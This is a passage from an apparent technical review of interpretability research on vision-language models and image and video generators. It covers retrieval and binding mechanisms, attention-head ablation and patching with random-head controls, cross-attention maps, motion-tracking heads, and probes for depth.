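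Similar representations would not guarantee similar computations either. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) compared how three vision-language models perform the same task on text and on pictures, such as counting the bananas in a list or in a photograph. On average, a model's circuit for the text version and its circuit for the picture version shared only 18% of their components. The parts that processed the question and produced the answer were largely interchangeable, but those that processed the list or the photograph were not. The vectors for the photograph became similar to those for the text only in later layers. These comparisons were made within single models, so they don't directly test whether separately trained models converge.

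## Intervention experiments on models that read text and images

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures by converting each picture into tokens, which a language model then processes together with the question. It has to find the relevant information among hundreds of image tokens and move it to the position where it produces the answer. Language models have to do something similar with long texts, and researchers studied that case first. They removed or altered part of the computation, then checked whether the model could still find a fact and connect it to the right object.

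### Heads that retrieve a fact from a long text

An induction head uses a repeated token to locate what to copy, but a question about a long document may not repeat the words just before the answer. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for heads that copy the answer even without that repetition, which they call retrieval heads.

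Researchers hid a sentence, the "needle", in an unrelated text of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and asked the model a question that could be answered only from that sentence. In one needle, the best thing to do in San Francisco on a sunny day was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. As the model wrote its answer, the researchers recorded which token each attention head weighted most. A head copies a token if its most heavily weighted token is in the needle and the model is producing that same token. The head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that it copies, so a head that copies nine of ten tokens scores 0.9.

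In models from four families, only about 3% to 6% of heads had an average score above 0.1. Masking the 50 highest-scoring heads brought every model's score on the needle test below 50, whereas masking 50 random heads did much less harm. The models still wrote fluent sentences but made up the answer, for example recommending a trip to the beach. With fewer heads masked, a model might mention the sandwich from the correct answer but leave out the park, so retrieval is spread across the heads. Masking also damaged step-by-step reasoning, in which a model keeps referring back to the question, but hardly affected answers given directly from memory.

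The retrieval score counts only literal copying. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that it can miss heads that find a relevant passage for the model to paraphrase or reason about. Because the score is averaged over many tests, it also hides changes in which heads are active within a single answer. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) reports that different heads retrieve information at different steps of an answer, and that removing the heads active at a given step severely reduces performance.

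Some retrieval heads retrieve images as well as text. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) masked 58 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, the top 5%, and the model failed to retrieve either text or images from long inputs. Masking the heads identified with 8,000-token inputs also reduced accuracy on inputs of 100,000 to 131,000 tokens, to 0% for images and 9.1% for text.

### Connecting the jar to the coin

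Suppose a model reads "the box holds the key, the jar holds the coin" and has to say what the jar holds. Because the sentence mentions two objects, the model has to track which object is in which container. Researchers call this binding.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, propose that the model adds a matching mark to both members of a pair:

activations of "box" = box + container mark 1, and of "key" = key + object mark 1

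activations of "jar" = jar + container mark 2, and of "coin" = coin + object mark 2

When asked about the jar, the model looks for the object whose mark matches the jar's. The marks don't depend on which containers or objects the sentence mentions.

Activation patching can test this proposal:

1. Run the model on a second sentence, "the bag holds the ring, the tin holds the stamp", and record the activations of "ring" at every layer.
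2. Run it on the original sentence, but replace the activations of "key" with those of "ring". Keep the activations of the other words fixed, so that the change cannot spread to "jar" or "coin".
3. Ask what each container holds.

If the activations of "ring" contained "in the bag", the model would have no object to match to the box. If they contain only the ring's identity and object mark 1, the model should answer that the box holds the ring and the jar still holds the coin. Feng and Steinhardt ran the equivalent experiment with people and countries on a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and the model matched the substituted country to the person in the same position in the original text.

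In a more direct test, they changed the marks but not the objects. They subtracted the average activations of the first country from those of the second, over many texts. Since the countries varied at random, their identities cancelled out, leaving the difference between the two marks. In the example, adding this difference to "key" and subtracting it from "coin" should make the model answer that the box holds the coin. Swapping the containers' marks as well should restore the original pairs. The table gives the accuracy in the experiment with people and countries, counting an answer as correct if it matches the original pairs:

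| Marks swapped | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

When the researchers used random vectors instead, accuracy stayed between 0.97 and 1.00, so the disturbance alone does not explain the changed answers. This is strong evidence that the model uses the marks. Feng and Steinhardt found these marks in every sufficiently large model of two families, but they also found a question-answering task that a model solved in another way.

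The marks could still represent something simple, such as order. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped the position codes of the two people, the answers barely changed, so the model was not matching by location in the text. But *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found directions in the activations that encode whether an item came first, second or third, and shifting the activations along them changed the binding.

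*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) argues that a model can retrieve a bound item in three ways, only one of which uses order. If "jar" and "coin" are the second pair in a list, the model can use the jar's position to return the second object, look for the pair that contains "jar", or follow a pointer that already identifies "coin". The pointer fails if a researcher patches it into a text without a coin.

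The balance between these mechanisms can depend on training. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) compared models trained only on text with models also trained on images, using texts that described up to eight objects. The text-only models relied mainly on order, while the image-trained models mainly matched content and performed better on texts unlike those in training.

To track which features belong to which object in an image, models can use location in place of order. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that vision-language models bind features using spatial indices that do not depend on what the object is. They traced binding errors, such as confusing a red square and a blue circle with a blue square and a red circle, to failures of these indices. According to *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), most of the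 spatial information comes from the image encoder, and the language model adds a secondary signal. Amplifying these signals corrected binding errors in natural images. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) links errors to interference in attention between objects that share a feature, and tests whether models do better if they first write out each object's coordinates.

### How a picture reaches the answer

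Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, asked ten models to name the main object in a photograph. To block a head's access to the image, they replaced the keys and values of the image tokens with averages. Blocking heads one at a time in LLaVA-1.5-7B showed that, in 80% of cases, no head accounted for more than 5% of the difference in the correct answer's score.

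One explanation is that heads can replace each other. Suppose two heads both carry the information "dog", and the score for "dog" is 1 when both work, 0.9 when only one works, and 0 when neither does. Blocking either head alone lowers the score by only 0.1, which makes both heads look unimportant.

Kim and colleagues therefore blocked many different groups of heads and fitted a linear formula to the scores:

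predicted score = b + θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + …

Each x is 1 if the head is working and 0 if it is blocked, and θ is the head's estimated contribution. In the two-head example, turning on one head adds 0.9 when the other is blocked and 0.1 when the other is working, so each θ is the average, 0.5. For real models, the formula explained, on average, more than 77% of the variation in scores.

Keeping a fairly small set of the top heads was enough to reach 80% of the normal score. But the researchers had to block far more heads to lower the score below 20%, because the remaining heads could still perform much of the task. This redundancy increased with model size.

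How strongly an attention head attended to the picture did not correlate significantly with its contribution. Many of the same heads were important for similar objects, and the pattern changed little when the researchers reworded the question or replaced photographs with sketches and clip art.

Most of the information from the picture went directly to the last few tokens of the prompt, which introduce the model's reply. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, letting only three of these tokens attend to the picture preserved 97.7% of the score obtained with the most important heads alone. The words of the question received almost no information from the picture. Kim and colleagues conclude that the meaning of the question reaches the final tokens first, and that heads then transfer the relevant visual information to them. Only some of the object's image tokens contributed, along with a few from the background.

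Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, also found that attention maps are a poor guide to a model's accuracy. Across 3,090 questions, how fragmented a model's attention was had a correlation of 0.001 with whether its answer was correct. But hiding the 30% of image patches that received the most attention reduced accuracy by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 in PaliGemma. The models need the information in those patches, but attending to them does not guarantee a correct answer.

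The models also differed in how widely they spread important information. When Mann and colleagues removed five neurons chosen with a probe, LLaVA's accuracy at identifying objects fell by 8.3 percentage points. PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL lost at most one point even when the researchers disabled about half of one layer's dimensions.

### Separate heads for seeing and counting

Counting requires a model to combine information from several parts of a picture. Che, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Counting Circuits*, studied this mainly in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which counted up to ten black dots correctly 76% of the time. They made 100 pairs of pictures with different numbers of dots but layouts as similar as possible. They then copied activations from the run on one picture into the run on the other, one layer and one group of tokens at a time, and recorded how often the answer changed to the first picture's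 count, for example from "three" to "five".

Before layer 15, copying the image tokens often changed the answer. From layer 15 onwards, the effect of copying them dropped sharply, while the effect of copying the last prompt token rose and peaked at layer 23. Information about the count therefore seems to move from the image tokens to the last prompt token between about layers 15 and 22. Copying the question's tokens had almost no effect, which agrees with what Kim and colleagues found for naming objects.

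The researchers patched each head individually to find the ones involved. They classed a head as important if patching it changed the answer's score by more than 0.05 in the expected direction, and 43 of the 784 heads met this threshold. They then converted each head's output into the words it made more likely.

Two groups of important heads promoted number words. Routing heads, mostly in layers 18 to 24, attended strongly to the picture and seem to turn visual information into a number. Aggregation heads, in later layers, attended little to the picture and seem to collect numerical information that earlier layers had written to the residual stream. For a picture of three dots, one routing head and one aggregation head each promoted the Chinese character for "three" most strongly.

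The patching shows that these heads affect the count, but the evidence that some route information and others aggregate it comes from where the heads attend and which words they promote. Researchers could test this division by blocking the routing heads and checking whether the aggregation heads stop promoting the right number. Che and colleagues acknowledge that backup heads make it impractical to isolate a complete circuit.

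They also trained the model on 8,000 simple pictures of dots and polygons, encouraging selected layers to attend to the objects and sharpening the attention of the counting heads. Accuracy on a test with real photographs rose from 58.8% to 64.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same pictures reached 61.7%, so slightly more than half of the improvement did not depend on the circuit analysis. Scores on three broader tests of visual reasoning rose by an average of 1.5 points, and ordinary fine-tuning accounted for about 1 point of that.

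The researchers attribute this wider benefit to heads that counting shares with other tasks. They measured the overlap between two tasks by listing the 20 most important heads for each, then dividing the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one. Counting had an overlap of more than 33%, or about ten shared heads, with tasks that require more reasoning, and minimal overlap with recognising colours.

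### The same question in text and in pictures

As the previous section described, Nikankin and colleagues found that a model uses largely different components to answer the same question about text and about a picture. They tested three vision-language models on five tasks: counting objects, doing simple sums, identifying a colour from an object's position, recalling facts about a person or landmark, and judging the mood of a scene. The sums, for example, appeared either as typed text or as a picture of the numbers.

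To find a circuit, the researchers paired each prompt with another that had a different answer. They used gradients to estimate how much the answer would change if each attention head or MLP neuron received its activation from the other prompt, because testing every component separately would take too long. They then looked for the smallest set of top-ranked components that preserved more than 80% of the model's preference for the correct answer when all the other components received activations from the other prompt. On average, the circuit contained 7% of the components for text and 15% for pictures.

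Large circuits overlap by chance, so the researchers corrected for the overlap of random circuits of the same size:

corrected overlap = (measured overlap − random overlap) / (1 − random overlap)

If two circuits overlap by 28% and random ones by 10%, the overlap corrected for chance is 0.18/0.90, or 20%. The researchers calculated this separately for three parts of the prompt. They also swapped each part of the text circuit with the corresponding part of the picture circuit to see whether the circuits still worked.

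| Part of the prompt | Corrected overlap | Effect of exchanging the parts |
|---|---|---|
| The text or picture itself | Almost 0% | As harmful as using random components |
| The question | 12% | Little |
| The position where the answer begins | 38% | Little |

Comparing only the lists of components would not have shown how similarly the model handles the question in both versions. The picture's tokens resemble text only in later layers, after much of their information has moved to later positions in the prompt.

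Nikankin and colleagues tested whether this delay lowers accuracy. They ran the model on a picture, recorded the image-token activations from layers in the model's second half, and put them into earlier layers during a second run. This method, which they call back-patching, gives the later layers a second pass over image tokens that already resemble text.

Average accuracy on pictures rose by 4.6 percentage points, closing about 32% of the gap between pictures and text. The largest gain was 17.8 points, for one model at judging mood, and the other 14 results averaged less than 4 points. Another model gained only 0.3 points at recalling facts.

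The extra computation might have helped by itself. The researchers also tried many combinations of layers and reported the best, which makes a positive result more likely. As a control, they applied similar back-patching to the text versions, and in about 79% of cases the gain was smaller than for pictures. This supports the idea that a delay hurts the models' performance on pictures, but the control is imperfect because the models were already more accurate on text and had less room to improve.

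### Heads for different kinds of reasoning

In *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) looked for specialised heads in six models from three families. They divided 1,409 questions into 5,744 steps and labelled each step with one of eight functions, including recognising objects, recalling knowledge and doing mathematics. They then trained a probe for every head to distinguish each function from the others. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fewer than 7% of heads had a probe accuracy above 90% for any function.

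For each function, they masked the 10% of heads with the highest accuracy and compared the result with masking the same number of random heads. The difference was sometimes very large and sometimes small. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, mathematics accuracy, as judged by a language model, was 65.9% with random heads masked and 0% with the selected heads masked. In one of the Gemma models, object recognition on another measure was 67.6% with random heads masked and 63.5% with the selected heads masked.

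An accuracy of zero could mean that the model had lost its mathematical ability or that it could no longer write a sensible answer at all. Jiang and colleagues therefore also masked heads selected for a different function and found that this did less damage. This comparison is better evidence of specialisation than the one with random heads.

The selection method may also favor heads in informative layers, because each probe received the head's output together with the average output of all heads in its layer. A head that carries little information itself could therefore achieve high probe accuracy. If the selected heads cluster in such layers while the random ones are spread throughout the model, masking the selected heads may do more harm only because their layers are more important.

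### Comparing discovered heads with random ones

A fairer control uses random heads from the same layers. If a discovered set has five heads in layer 20 and two in layer 21, each random set should too. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (Kadir and Sonntag, 2026) used this control to test common methods for finding visual heads.

These methods rank heads by how much attention they give to the part of a picture that a question concerns. Kadir and Sonntag varied three choices in this procedure and selected the top 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B for each of the 12 combinations. They measured attention at the question's words, at the last token of the prompt or at the words of the answer. The question either asked about a panel by number or asked the model to find an object, and the pictures came from one of two collections.

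Repeating a method on two halves of the same data left 96 to 99 of the 100 heads the same. Changing the picture collection typically left 84 in common, changing the question type left 55, and changing where attention was measured left only 49. A method can therefore give a stable list of heads that a slightly different method would not reproduce.

The researchers then tested each set of heads in two ways. To see whether the model needed the heads, they blocked the heads from reading the picture during a multiple-choice question and measured how much the correct answer's probability fell. They subtracted the fall for an unrelated picture to remove general effects of the blocking. To see whether the heads could control the answer, they showed the model four pictures in a grid and forced the heads to attend to either the correct picture or a wrong one.

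In the first test, some heads were found by asking about an object and measuring attention at the question's words. For the two picture collections, masking these heads lowered the correct answer's probability by 0.116 and 0.126 more than it did for an unrelated picture. Both effects were larger than that of any of the 250 random sets from the same layers, which averaged almost zero. Masking the heads found from attention at the last token, or the 100 heads with the most attention to pictures overall, had no larger effect than masking their controls. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding that attention weight is a poor guide to importance.

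The other sets found from the question's words also beat all of their random controls, but Kadir and Sonntag drew only 20 controls for each set. With 20 controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which rises above 0.05 after correcting for the 12 methods tested. With 250 controls, it can be as low as 1/251, or about 0.004. The other sets' failure to pass the corrected test is therefore not evidence that they are unimportant. In a separate test that hid individual pictures in a grid, all eight sets found from the question's or answer's words had substantial effects.

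In the second test, no discovered set of heads controlled the answer better than random sets from the same layers. The random sets' scores ranged from −0.34 to +0.84. A positive score means that directing attention to the correct picture made the correct answer more likely. The studies that introduced these methods had each compared their heads with only one random set. With so much variation, the same discovered heads could look exceptional or useless depending on which random set was chosen.

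The strength of the intervention may explain why random heads worked. Kadir and Sonntag used the standard setting, which adds 10,000 to a head's matching scores for the chosen region, so that after softmax nearly all of the head's attention goes there. Forcing 100 heads to do this may carry information about the region into the answer regardless of what those heads normally do. A pilot with weaker steering suggested that several discovered sets might then stand out from random heads, so some heads may control the answer under milder interventions.

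The evidence from the successful sets supports the claim that some heads matter much more than others in the same layers, but that many heads contribute to the effect, not just a few. One hundred heads are about 9% of the model's total. Using only the top 20 reduced the effect to between 0.015 and 0.036, while using 160 increased it to about 0.15.

Where the information arrives may also depend on the task. Kadir and Sonntag got the full effect when they blocked their strongest set of heads only at the question and the answer options, and no effect when they blocked them only at the last token. But Kim and colleagues found that almost no information from the picture reached the words of the question. Multiple-choice options name the possible objects, so a model can compare the picture with each name as it reads it, while Kim and colleagues' open question contained no such names. The two studies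 also used different models and selected heads in different ways.

The effect of removing retrieval heads has held up under the stricter control in at least some tasks. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) selected heads in Qwen and Gemma models using one set of inputs, then removed them and tested the models on another set. Removing these heads impaired the models' ability to produce the next relevant item more than removing the same number of other heads from the same layers did.

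In their counting experiments, Che and colleagues patched whole groups of tokens, so the move they found from image tokens to the last prompt token does not depend on how they selected heads. The claim that particular heads route or aggregate the count does depend on that selection, and would be stronger if random heads from the same layers had less effect on the answer. The finding that text and picture circuits can exchange their question and answer parts is less vulnerable to this problem, because Nikankin and colleagues compared the exchanged parts with random components and did not claim that one fixed set of heads performs the task.

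## Attention maps in image and video generators

In models that answer questions about pictures, how strongly an attention head attends to a region is a poor measure of the head's importance. Researchers studying generators still use attention maps widely, mostly to match regions of a picture to words in the prompt.

### From a word to a region

In a generator with cross-attention, each image position gives a weight to each word in the prompt. The weights for one word, such as "monkey", form a small grid for each head, layer and denoising step. *What the DAAM* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) combined these grids into a single map per word for Stable Diffusion 2. Because the layers of the model's U-Net work at different resolutions, the researchers enlarged every grid to the size of the image before adding the grids up over all heads, layers and steps.

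To get an outline, they kept the pixels whose value was at least a set fraction, such as 40%, of the map's own maximum. If the average weight for "monkey" peaks at 0.5, the outline includes every pixel at 0.2 or above. If the weight for a comma peaks at 0.02, the cutoff is 0.008, so the comma gets an outline too, even though it receives hardly any attention.

Tang and colleagues compared the outlines with objects that two people had marked by hand in 200 generated pictures. Half the prompts were ordinary captions, and half were captions with nouns swapped at random to produce unlikely scenes. For common objects, the overlap (intersection over union, the score used in *GAN Dissection*) was 64.8% with ordinary captions and 60.8% with swapped nouns. Marking the whole picture would have scored about 20%, and the best network trained on hand-drawn outlines scored 84% and 80%. The maps locate objects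 fairly well, although nobody trained the generator to do so.

Words such as "running" don't describe something with a clear outline, so the researchers asked people to rate the maps for those words. Maps for verbs and adjectives scored close to "good" on a five-point scale, while those for numbers and adverbs scored closer to "fair". These ratings measure only how plausible a map looks, and the same map could look plausible for both "running" and "quickly".

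The maps for adjectives extended well beyond the objects they described. On average, an adjective's map covered 78% of its noun's map, while the noun's map covered only 62% of the adjective's. To see whether the surroundings also took on the property, Tang and colleagues held the attention weights fixed, which preserves the layout, and changed only the adjective. When they replaced "rusty" with "wooden" in a prompt about a shovel in a clean shed, the shed became wooden too. They showed only a few examples, but in these the adjective's effect matched the area its map covered.

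When a prompt named two similar objects, such as "a giraffe and a zebra", the model drew both 52% of the time, compared with 61% for less similar pairs. It drew both in more than 70% of cases when the two words' attention maps overlapped little, and in at most 36% when they overlapped heavily. The overlap may be a result of the failure rather than its cause, because if the model draws only a giraffe, both maps can mark only that animal.

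### What an average can hide

Suppose one head gives a word a weight of 0.8 at the object on the left and 0 at the object on the right, and another head does the reverse. Their average is 0.4 at both objects, the same as if each head had given 0.4 to both.

Park, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*, found a similar case in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The prompt asked for "a mouse and other office objects" on a desk, and the model drew both an animal and a computer mouse. The attention map averaged over all heads highlighted both. The 30 heads most relevant to animals highlighted only the animal, and the 30 most relevant to electronics highlighted only the computer mouse.

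The researchers ranked the model's 128 cross-attention heads for each of 34 concepts, using ten example words per concept. While the model generated random pictures, they gave each head one word per concept and counted how often each concept received the most attention. They then tested the ranking on 100 pictures of animals by comparing the heads' attention maps with the output of an automatic segmentation network. The overlap was 77.7% for the top 30 heads for animals, 75.4% for all heads together, and 61.7% for the bottom 30.

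The top 30 heads' advantage over the average of all heads is fragile. At the same cutoff, the top 20 scored 70.0% and the top 40 scored 74.1%, both below that average, and the researchers chose 30 using the same set of prompts. The 16-point gap between the top and bottom heads is stronger evidence that heads differ in what they mark.

Averaging over denoising steps can hide changes too. The visualisation system in *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) keeps the steps separate so users can see when two words compete for the same area. When Wang and colleagues searched for their spatial relation head, they averaged over steps because the maps usually changed smoothly from one step to the next, but they kept heads and layers separate.

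### Comparing the outputs of attention

Attention weights also don't show how much each word contributes to a patch, because a head multiplies each weight by the word's value vector. Suppose a patch gives "the" a weight of 0.8 and "red" a weight of 0.2, but the value vector of "the" has length 0.1 and that of "red" has length 5. Their contributions have lengths of 0.08 and 1, so "red" changes the patch far more despite its smaller weight. *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (2026) reports that disturbing several attention sinks, which are tokens that receive large attention weights, had only limited effects on the pictures that diffusion models generated.

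In *ConceptAttention*, Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025) therefore compared attention outputs (the weighted sums of values) in FLUX.1. Their method can also make a map for a word that isn't in the prompt, such as "sky". With joint attention, a researcher would otherwise have to add the word to the prompt, which would change the picture.

The researchers instead add concept tokens, such as "dragon", "sky" and "background", which pass through the generator's existing text weights. These tokens receive information from the image tokens and from each other, but the image and prompt tokens receive none from them, so adding them doesn't change the picture. In each layer, the researchers take the dot product of each patch's output with each concept's output, then apply softmax over the concepts. With only two concepts, a patch that scores 3 for "dragon" and 0 for "sky" gets shares of about 95%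 and 5%. Averaging these shares over several layers gives the map.

Helbling and colleagues tested the maps on real photographs. They added noise to each photograph, ran it through FLUX.1, and compared the resulting maps with hand-marked outlines. ImageNet-Segmentation contains 4,276 photographs, each with one main object. PascalVOC has photographs with one or several kinds of object. The table gives the average overlap in per cent:

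| Method | Network | ImageNet-Segmentation | PascalVOC, one kind of object | PascalVOC, several kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptAttention | FLUX.1 | 71.04 | 76.45 | 51.39 |
| Attention weights | FLUX.1 | 59.90 | 54.77 | 27.04 |
| DAAM | SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion model with a U-Net | 64.56 | 55.95 | 10.97 |
| Attention weights | DINO, trained on pictures without labels | 69.44 | 64.33 | Not tested |

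The two FLUX.1 rows are the fairest comparison because they use the same network. Attention outputs beat attention weights on all three tests, with the largest margins on photographs containing several kinds of object and on PascalVOC photographs containing just one. When the concepts could not attend to each other, the method's score on ImageNet-Segmentation fell from 71.04 to 61.96. Helbling and colleagues suggest that attention between concepts helps keep them distinct. The maps were most accurate with a moderate amount of noise, even though noise hides the photograph.

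These scores show that FLUX.1 contains accurate information about where objects are, but not that a word in the prompt shaped a region, because the concept tokens are designed not to affect the picture. The method resembles a probe in this respect, except that it needs no training.

### Heads that follow movement in video

A video generator has to match patches across frames as well as match them to words. Unlike Open-Sora, CogVideoX has no separate temporal layers. In *Controlling Motion Transfer in Diffusion Transformers via Attention Heads*, Jung, Park and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar division of work between CogVideoX's attention heads.

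A head's attention weights can be laid out as a table with every token along both sides, listed frame by frame. A head that attends within frames fills blocks along the table's main diagonal, while one that attends to the same location in other frames fills diagonal stripes away from it. The researchers compared each head's table with templates of these patterns and labelled the heads spatial or temporal.

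A match with the template does not prove that a head follows movement, because a head that always attended to the same location in the next frame would also match the stripes perfectly. The researchers therefore built a displacement map for each head. For each patch in one frame, they found the patch in another frame that received the highest attention weight and subtracted the coordinates. If the patch in column 4, row 7 attends most to column 6, row 7 of the next frame, its displacement is (2, 0), or two patches to the right.

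They compared these maps with optical flow, a separate network's estimate of how each part of the reference clip moves. One measure was the average cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if they agree and −1 if they are opposite. In the example, a true movement of (4, 0) would give a cosine of 1, although the head's estimate is only half as large. The other measure, a correlation, also accounts for the size of the movement. Temporal heads scored higher than spatial heads on both measures, in CogVideoX and in a second generator, Wan.

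The researchers then used the heads to transfer movement from a reference clip to a new video, for example from a car to an aeroplane. They did this without changing the generator's weights. During the early denoising steps, they adjusted the noisy video until the displacements in its temporal heads matched those of the reference. They also copied value vectors from heads with sharply concentrated attention to preserve the layout.

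Motion fidelity, which measures how closely the new movement follows the reference, was 66.2 using displacements from the temporal heads, 63.1 using all heads, and 53.6 using only spatial heads. But the score is also very sensitive to the number of rounds of adjustment, falling from 66.2 with 12 rounds to 50.1 with 10 and 56.0 with 15. The advantage over using all heads is small by comparison, so the agreement with optical flow is better evidence that temporal and spatial heads differ.

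Copying values from the concentrated heads helped keep objects in place, while copying them from all heads produced visible flaws. The same copying let the researchers turn a rhino into a lion or a bear without changing the scene's layout.

Attention between frames can match patches that look alike but belong to different things. In some tests, these mismatches moved the background instead of the object. Jung and colleagues reduced such errors by comparing features separately to find the best match, then choosing whichever of the four patches with the most attention was closest to it. This correction sometimes followed the reference video too closely and made a penguin walk like a bear. Such videos could score higher on motion fidelity, so a high score does not guarantee natural movement.

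Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MotionEnhancer*, ranked the attention heads in a newer CogVideoX model by how strong and continuous their diagonal stripes were. They then trained vision-language models to produce maps similar to the word-to-video maps from the top half of the heads. Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 52.8% to 57.0% on a test of questions about movement. The maps may contain useful information about movement, but the additional training could account for some of the gain.

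### Generators that produce image tokens in order

In *Autoregressive Image Generation Needs Only a Few Lines of Cached Tokens*, Qin, Lv and colleagues (2025) used 300 prompts to examine attention in Janus-Pro, an autoregressive generator that produces 576 image tokens row by row. Each new token attended mostly to the prompt, the first few image tokens, and its neighbours in the picture. Neighbours in the picture can be far apart in the sequence, because the tokens form a 24 × 24 grid and the token directly above the current one comes 24 places earlier.

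As the picture grew, the model attended less to each earlier image token but kept attending to the prompt. In early layers, the average prompt token eventually received up to 20 times as much weight as the average image token. Some of the decline is automatic, because the weights must add up to 1 however many tokens there are, but that doesn't explain why nearby tokens kept more weight than distant ones.

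Qin and colleagues tested which image tokens mattered by deleting most of them from the model's memory during generation. They kept one-sixth: the first tokens, the most recent rows, and a selection from those in between. The table shows what happened when they left out one of these groups. The first score measures how much the generated pictures differ from real ones (lower is better), and the second measures how well they match the prompt (higher is better).

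| Image tokens kept | Difference from real pictures | Match with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All | 23.85 | 0.73 |
| First, recent and selected middle tokens | 22.86 | 0.71 |
| No first tokens | 203.38 | 0.04 |
| No recent rows | 79.96 | 0.13 |
| No middle tokens | 24.80 | 0.67 |

In this experiment, the groups that received the most attention were also the ones the model needed, though perhaps for different reasons. The recent rows probably supply the colours and edges that the next row has to continue. The first tokens might supply the overall style, as Qin and colleagues believe, or they might be attention sinks whose removal disrupts the distribution of weights. The experiment does not show which explanation is right.

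In *Understand Before You Generate*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) saw the same pattern in LlamaGen, which receives a category such as "dog" instead of a written prompt. In every layer and position they showed, attention went mainly to the category token and to neighbouring image tokens. They also trained a probe to identify the pictured category from the activations. Its accuracy rose as more of the picture became available, then fell in the last quarter of generation, which suggests that the model does not maintain a stable representation of the whole picture.

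They blamed this partly on too much reliance on neighbours. To fix it, they blocked random attention connections during training and rewarded similar activations at different positions and in different views of the same picture. Probe accuracy rose from 21% to 55%, and the pictures improved. Because they changed several things at once, the improvement does not prove that local attention had caused the problem.

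### Why a patch attends to a word

A clear attention map for "monkey" has at least two possible explanations. The word may have led the generator to put a monkey there, or the patches may match the word because they already look like part of a monkey. ConceptAttention shows that recognition alone can produce a clear map, since maps from FLUX.1 located objects in photographs the model had not generated.

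The second explanation is less likely to apply to maps from early steps, because little of the picture is visible yet. *Diffusion Probe* (2026) found that early maps in FLUX can predict whether an object will come out well. Successful objects tend to have compact, stable maps, whereas the attention for failed ones tends to spread over unrelated regions or keep shifting. These predictions are useful for stopping a poor picture early. But the starting noise could affect both the map and the finished object, so an accurate prediction does not prove that the attention determined the outcome.

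An attention map's word labels can also be misleading, because T5's vector for a noun can contain information about how the objects are arranged, as in the small generators that Wang and colleagues trained. With the prompt "red square is above blue circle", the square's patches might attend strongly to "circle". On a map this would look like confusion between the two shapes, but the patches could be getting the square's position from that word.

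## Probes for depth, motion and physical plausibility

Attention maps show where a generator takes information from, and some attention heads in video generators follow moving objects from frame to frame. The maps don't show whether the network represents an object's distance from the camera, or whether its activations distinguish a physically possible movement from an impossible one. Researchers test for this by training probes on the activations.

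### Depth in an image generator

Stable Diffusion 1 learned from pictures without depth information. To test whether it represents depth anyway, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, generated 1,000 pictures in 15 denoising steps each and kept 617 of them. One separate network marked the main object in each finished picture, and another estimated relative depth at every pixel. They used both networks' outputs as labels to train linear probes on the generator's self-attention layers, one for each layer and step.

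They measured object overlap with the Dice score, which is twice the area two regions share, divided by the sum of their areas. Two regions with an intersection over union of 0.33 have a Dice score of 0.5. As controls, they probed the autoencoder that turns latents into pictures and a generator with random weights.

| Activations probed | Denoising step | Object overlap (higher is better) | Depth error (lower is better) |
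|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Autoencoder | 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Generator | 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Autoencoder | 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Generator with random weights, best result | 15 | 0.30 | 0.95 |

A probe could outline the main object by the second denoising step, when the picture still looked like noise to a person. The outside networks failed on the same partly denoised pictures, and the depth network did not succeed until step 11. This comparison favours the generator, because it was trained to estimate what lies under the noise. A fairer test would have run the outside networks on the generator's own estimate of the finished picture.

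To test whether the generator uses this information, Chen and colleagues shifted the object's outline by 90 to 120 pixels in each direction. During the first five steps, they adjusted the activations until the probe's output matched the shifted outline, then let the generator finish with the same prompt and starting noise. The median overlap between the shifted outline and the object was 0.69 in the new pictures, compared with 0.46 in the unedited ones. A similar edit to the depth map reduced the median depth error from 1.02 to 0.63. Edits at later steps could not effectively move the object.

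The outside networks scored these edits on the finished pictures, so a change that only misled the probe would not have counted. The results are therefore good evidence that the activations help determine the layout. In a few hand-made examples, the researchers added a second object to the depth map, and the object looked smaller or more blurred when they placed it farther away.

### Running a video generator backwards

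Probing a video generator for physics is harder. The useful tests use existing clips of possible and impossible events, but the generator did not produce those clips, so there are no recorded activations to probe. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) recovered approximate activations by running the sampler in reverse.

In a flow model, each sampling step moves the latent z a short way along the predicted velocity v, where h is the size of the step:

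forward: z_next = z + h · v(z)

backward: z ≈ z_next − h · v(z_next)

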